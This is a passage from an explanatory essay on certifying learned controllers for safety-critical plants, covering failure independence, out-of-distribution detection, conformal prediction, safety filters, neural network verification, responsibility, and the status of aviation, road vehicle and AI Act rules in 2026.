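A better answer to the testing problem is to divide the claim. Suppose tests show that the controller gives a dangerous command less than once in 100,000 hours, and that a separate protective device fails less than once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Multiplying the two gives one accident in a billion hours, and the tests take 300,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 staged emergencies for the device. (If each result has 95% confidence, the two together have at least 90%.)

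The multiplication assumes that the controller and the protective device fail independently. If one in a hundred of the controller's dangerous commands comes from a thermometer fault that also keeps the protective device from detecting the danger, the accident rate is at least one in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

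The new United Nations rules on automated driving require a system to perform at least at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is higher than average driving, which includes people driving drunk or looking at a phone, so crash statistics that compare a fleet with ordinary traffic don't settle whether a system meets it. The rules also leave open how to measure that level. A British proposal from May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the level. Manufacturers could then end up with different standards, since one might compare its car with a model of a reference driver and another might check a list of behaviours.

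### When conditions change

To address the second premise, engineers first list the conditions in which the component may run. In driving, this list is called the operational design domain. For the tank, it might require the thermometer's noise variance to stay below 3, the inflow to stay below some figure and the water to stay within 10 degrees of its target. A condition is useful only if something can check it during operation. For example, a car that measures visibility can check "no heavy fog", but no car can check "no unusual vehicles".

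EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that authorities ask applicants for the boundaries of this domain and a way to detect data drift after the system enters service. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that high average accuracy is not enough, because engineers must identify the situations in which a model's confidence decreases.

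Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch dangerous changes that nobody thought to list. The software scores how unfamiliar each input is, for example by measuring how far the network's internal representation of it is from those of the training examples, or how much several separately trained networks disagree about it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a fallback. The tank's alarm on squared surprises is a simple detector of this kind, and it usually caught the worn thermometer.

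Detectors for images are less dependable. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks then assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general without some assumption about what those inputs are like.

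False alarms are also a problem. A camera program that checks 10 images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. A car that stopped for each one would stop every ten seconds on average, too often to be usable. If one image in 100,000 is actually unfamiliar, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine.

An input can also look familiar after its meaning has changed. If a technician fits the tank with a heater twice as strong, every thermometer reading may still be in the usual range, so a detector that checks only the readings will miss the change. The program can detect the fault only by comparing the temperature it predicted with the one that followed.

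Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a learned component's output. Suppose an engineer borrows an accurate thermometer and records the learned estimator's error in 99 separate minutes, an hour apart so that neighbouring errors don't resemble each other. The engineer sorts the errors by size and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. The next error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among these errors, and in 95 of those ranks it is no larger than the margin. The true temperature therefore has a 95% probability of lying within this margin of the estimate, regardless of how the estimator works or how its errors are distributed.

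For the healthy tank, the margin is about 2 degrees. The proof holds only if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A worn thermometer breaks this condition. When the noise variance rises to 8, the variance of the estimator's error rises from 1 to 3, and the same margin covers the true temperature only 74% of the time.

The 95% is also an average over all minutes. If cold water arrives in 5% of them, the margin could be wrong during every delivery and the guarantee would still hold. An engineer can calibrate separately for deliveries, but only after recognising that they matter.

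In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès developed a method that doesn't require exchangeability. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. The long-run share of misses then approaches the chosen 5% for any sequence of data. With a step size of 0.05, the share is within 2 percentage points of that target after 1,000 minutes. However, the program needs the true temperature after every minute, which most plants can't provide, and misses may still come in a run just after something breaks. At times the method can meet the target only by making the margin infinitely wide, which gives a controller no useful information.

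So the second premise is reasonable for a plant with a few measured quantities and a model to compare them with, but it is the weakest of the four for a camera in traffic. The closure of lanes on Route 101 evidently did not trigger a stop in the Waymo cars that entered them.

### Blocking a bad command

If engineers can neither rule out rare failures by testing nor detect every change, they need a safeguard between the learned component and the plant. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch lets the complex controller run the plant as long as the simple one could still recover from the present state. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a simpler backup based on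 the control laws of the older 747.

The switch has to act well before the limit. Suppose the tank must never exceed +10 degrees and its heater takes two minutes to respond. If the water is warming by 2 degrees a minute, it will warm by another 4 degrees before the heater responds, so the simple controller has to take over at +6 or below.

A safety filter intervenes less. It leaves the learned component in charge and changes a command only as far as necessary. One common rule limits how fast the margin to the limit may shrink. Let the tank's margin be 10 − x, and let it shrink by at most half each minute. Ignoring disturbances, the water will be at x + u in the next minute, so

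10 − (x + u) ≥ (10 − x)/2, which gives u ≤ (10 − x)/2

At x = 8 the margin is 2. A learned rule outputs u = +3, which would take the water to 11, but the filter allows only +1, so the water goes to 9. If the rule keeps outputting large increases, the filter allows +0.5 and then +0.25, so the water goes to 9.5 and then 9.75 and never reaches 10. At x = 0 the filter allows anything up to +5, so it rarely interferes with normal operation. If the water gets to 12, the filter requires at least 1 degree of cooling.

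This guarantee fails when there are random disturbances. After the command of +1, the next temperature is 9 + w, where the disturbance w has a variance of 1, so it exceeds 10 about 16% of the time. If the learned rule always commands more heat, the filter halves the margin every minute and the disturbance then shifts it up or down. Over time the margin averages zero, and the water is above the limit half the time.

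The filter can leave room for the disturbance by allowing only u ≤ (10 − x)/2 − 3. At x = 8 it then requires at least 2 degrees of cooling. If no disturbance is larger than 3 degrees, the original guarantee holds again. Normally distributed disturbances have no largest value, so the margin can make a crossing unlikely but cannot rule it out. If the learned rule pushed upwards all the time, the water would settle around +4 and cross the limit about once in 19 years. A margin larger than 3 would make crossings rarer but reduce the usable range of the tank.

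All of this assumes that the filter receives the true temperature, but it works from an estimate. If the estimate has an error variance of 1, the chance that the temperature crosses the limit after the original filter allows the +1 rises from 16% to 24%. The filter could instead use the upper end of the conformal margin, which would turn an estimate of 8 into 10 and rule out any heating. If the thermometer reads 4 degrees too cold for long enough, the estimate is 8 when the water is at 12, and the original filter approves another degree of heat.

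The best argument against relying on a filter is that it needs a state estimate, and in the hardest applications engineers brought in a learned component because nobody could write down how to estimate the state. A filter that keeps a car away from pedestrians has to detect them first. If it uses the same camera network as the planner, it will miss the same pedestrians.

But preventing harm often takes less information than performing well. An emergency brake only needs a signal that something solid is in the way, which a separate radar can supply without classifying the object as a bicycle. In simulations of the Tempe crash, Volvo's own braking system did far better than Uber's more ambitious software did on the road. For the tank, a second thermometer and a mechanical cut-off at +10 would cost little and share almost nothing with the learned rule.

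A plant without a safe state is a harder problem. Google's cooling software can move a data centre to a neutral state and a car can usually pull over, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. An insulin pump can stop, which protects against an overdose but leaves the user without insulin after a few hours. In such plants the fallback has to be a controller that can run the plant by itself.

Standards bodies already accept the general idea. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) separates conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment from AI inside the safety function itself. EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools and suggests that a tool may not need qualification if all its outputs are fully and independently verified.

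A filter can hide a deteriorating controller, just as a good controller can hide a leaking valve, so engineers should log every time the filter intervenes. If it goes from overriding the learned rule once a month to ten times a day, the first premise has probably failed, even if the water has stayed below its limit.

### Proofs about a network

An engineer could try to prove that the network never produces bad outputs, instead of blocking them. Formal verification tools take a range of inputs and a condition on the output, then search for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the range or an input that breaks it. Testing a million readings can't prove that the condition always holds, because an untested reading might break it.

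A very small network shows how the tools work. Let

u = −½ · max(0, y) + ½ · max(0, y − 4)

This rule corrects half the reading up to 4 degrees and keeps the correction at −2 above that. Suppose we want to know whether it can ever turn the heater up when the reading is between 0 and 10. The quickest method is to bound each term separately. The first term lies between −5 and 0 and the second between 0 and 3, so u lies between −5 and +3. This bound doesn't rule out heating, although the network never heats in this range. The upper bound is loose because it combines the first term at y = 0 with the second at y = 10.

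Splitting the range at 4 settles the question. Below 4, the second term is zero and u falls from 0 to −2. Above 4, both terms are active, y cancels and u is exactly −2. Each unit of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools use better bounds and split only where the bounds are too loose.

The first serious test used networks with 300 such units, taken from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in the family replacing TCAS. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks had some of the required properties and found inputs that violated others. They also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is quick on every network.

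The tools have improved greatly since. Benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, have included an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. But at that size the tools prove only local statements, such as that no small change to one picture changes its label. Proofs about a whole control loop are harder, because the looseness in one minute's bounds carries over into the next and grows.

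The main limit on verification may be whether a property can be stated in terms of the network's inputs, rather than the network's size. "If the reading is above 8, the heater adjustment is at most +1" is easy to state, and a tool can check it. A tool can't check "If there is a pedestrian in the picture, the output includes a pedestrian", because nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures contain a pedestrian. Verification is therefore most useful for networks with a few physical inputs, like those for the tank, the insulin pump or ACAS Xu. For a camera network, an engineer can get further by proving a property of the filter. In the tank example, that proof takes one line of arithmetic.

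### Goals, criteria and responsibility

The first three premises could be true of a loop that still needs a person for something else, such as entering a meal into an insulin pump. An engineer can find most of the functions that need a person by going through the loop and checking who supplies each input. Goals, the criterion and responsibility are more controversial, because some people think a machine can never take them over.

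People who disagree about whether machines may choose their own goals are mostly talking about different levels of goal. One side argues that every machine serves a purpose somebody gave it, and that a machine that replaced this purpose with its own would have failed. The other side can point to how much has already been delegated, from the set points at Port Arthur to the dozens of intermediate goals a language-model agent chooses when asked for a measurement. Software can choose intermediate goals as long as somebody can check them against the purpose they serve. A person can set the purpose itself from outside the fast loop, as with a thermostat, and the fourth premise still holds.

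The criterion looks like the owner's business too, but software can learn it from what people do. For the tank, an operator who always corrects a fraction g of the estimated deviation behaves as if the weight on heater effort were

weight = (1 − g)/g²

An operator who corrects half the error behaves as if the weight were 2, as the designer chose, while one who corrects only a quarter behaves as if it were 12. A program could infer these weights from the logbook without anyone stating a preference. But the operator may have corrected a quarter out of caution about an unfamiliar heater, or because the knob was stiff, and the data can't separate what the operator wanted from what the operator believed or found convenient. A person should at least confirm a learned criterion before the controller uses it. This is an occasional task and doesn't require anyone in the loop.

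Responsibility is different because a machine can't bear it. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that an AI system may have control authority over some flight functions but is "not accountable for anything". When automation takes over work that people did, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. The roadmap also avoids human-centred language, on the grounds that calling software a copilot blurs who must answer for it and suggests that a pilot could reason with it.

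The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this shift doesn't work for machines that learn. He said their makers can't predict their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame, which leaves a "responsibility gap". His argument is strongest for components that keep learning after delivery. For a frozen network, the company decided what to test and when to sell, and it can be held responsible for those decisions even if it didn't foresee each output. Manufacturers have long been legally liable for defective products without proof of fault.

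Liability doesn't cover everything that people want from a responsible person. Someone who is refused a loan may want another person to consider the case and give reasons, and higher accuracy doesn't meet that demand. European data-protection law protects this demand for some decisions. The demand doesn't arise when the software controls a physical plant, such as a water tank. There, the fourth premise requires a named person or company to be responsible for the loop, but that person doesn't have to supervise it as it runs. For decisions about people, the premise may fail even when the software makes fewer mistakes than a clerk.

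### What aviation regulators accept

Rules for learned components in aircraft are mostly still drafts. The FAA roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The designer can assure the safety of learned AI before use, and must do so again for every new version. Nobody can do this for each version of learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this as a research topic that may require new regulations.

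A network that a company retrains every night counts as learned AI if each version passes its checks before it flies, and as learning AI if the new weights go straight into service. The FAA notes that the need for assurance limits how often a company can update the network.

The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but not its detailed guidance for showing compliance. That guidance relies on tracing the requirements for each part back to those for the whole aircraft, and a network's weights can't be traced in this way. The usual analysis of failure modes also works less well, since engineers may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour in advance. The FAA is gaining experience on individual projects, starting with lower-risk uses. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed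 no drafts.

An industry standard is meant to fill part of this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. The draft excludes any component whose failure could have worse than "major" effects. The committee chose this limit out of caution about a new technology, but the amount of testing required also supports it, since the next class up needs a hundred times as many failure-free hours.

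Under this draft, a reinforcement-learning policy like the one that controlled the plasma at TCV would not qualify for use in an aircraft, however well it performed. A later issue is supposed to cover reinforcement learning, and a report on the technique is due in mid-2027. The committee had aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in October, with a target of 31 December.

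Europe is writing general rules before it applies them to particular aircraft. EASA distinguishes four levels:

- Level 0 automates information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists people.
- Level 2 makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 runs with limited or no human intervention in real time.

EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave techniques beyond supervised and unsupervised learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation.

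Level 3 has only draft guidance. The concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning and considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, a test that few existing systems with a nominal supervisor would pass.

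### Roads, machines and the AI Act

Rules for road vehicles go further. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two instruments, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

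Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, and some light four-wheelers.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rest on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They don't set a failure rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. This approach is sensible because a finite test can show little about rare failures. But it makes the result depend on how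 hard the authority questions the argument, because a manufacturer can write a persuasive safety case around a test that left out construction zones. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the start of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

| Body | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Can the person be absent? |
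|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Roadmap from 2024, applied project by project | Learned AI. Learning AI remains a research topic | Existing rules on automation decide |
| SAE International and EUROCAE | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Frozen models trained on labelled examples, with effects no worse than "major" | The draft leaves out human factors |
| EASA | First proposal awaiting responses | Levels 1 and 2 | Only in draft guidance for Level 3 |
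| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026. Regulation 185 not yet in force | The whole driving task | Yes |
| ISO/IEC | Report from 2024, successor in draft | AI in and around safety functions of any equipment | Left to the rules for each industry |

Regulators are readier to accept a driverless car than a learned component in an airliner with two pilots. A car can usually stop within seconds, which helps meet the third premise. Human drivers also crash far more often than airline crews do, which makes the first premise easier to meet.

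The ISO/IEC document of 2024, which applies to industrial machinery and other equipment, is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. Its successor will be a technical specification in several parts. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* again includes in its scope conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. An engineer who wants a learned rule to control a real tank therefore has guidance to follow but no finished specification to certify against.

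The AI Act won't fill that gap soon. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved postponing the Act's high-risk rules, as Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products as a safety component. The amendments also exempt machinery.

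Work on the road rules continues. In October 2026 the American road safety regulator sent the UN group a paper listing possible further chapters. The list, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes remote assistance and driving through work zones.
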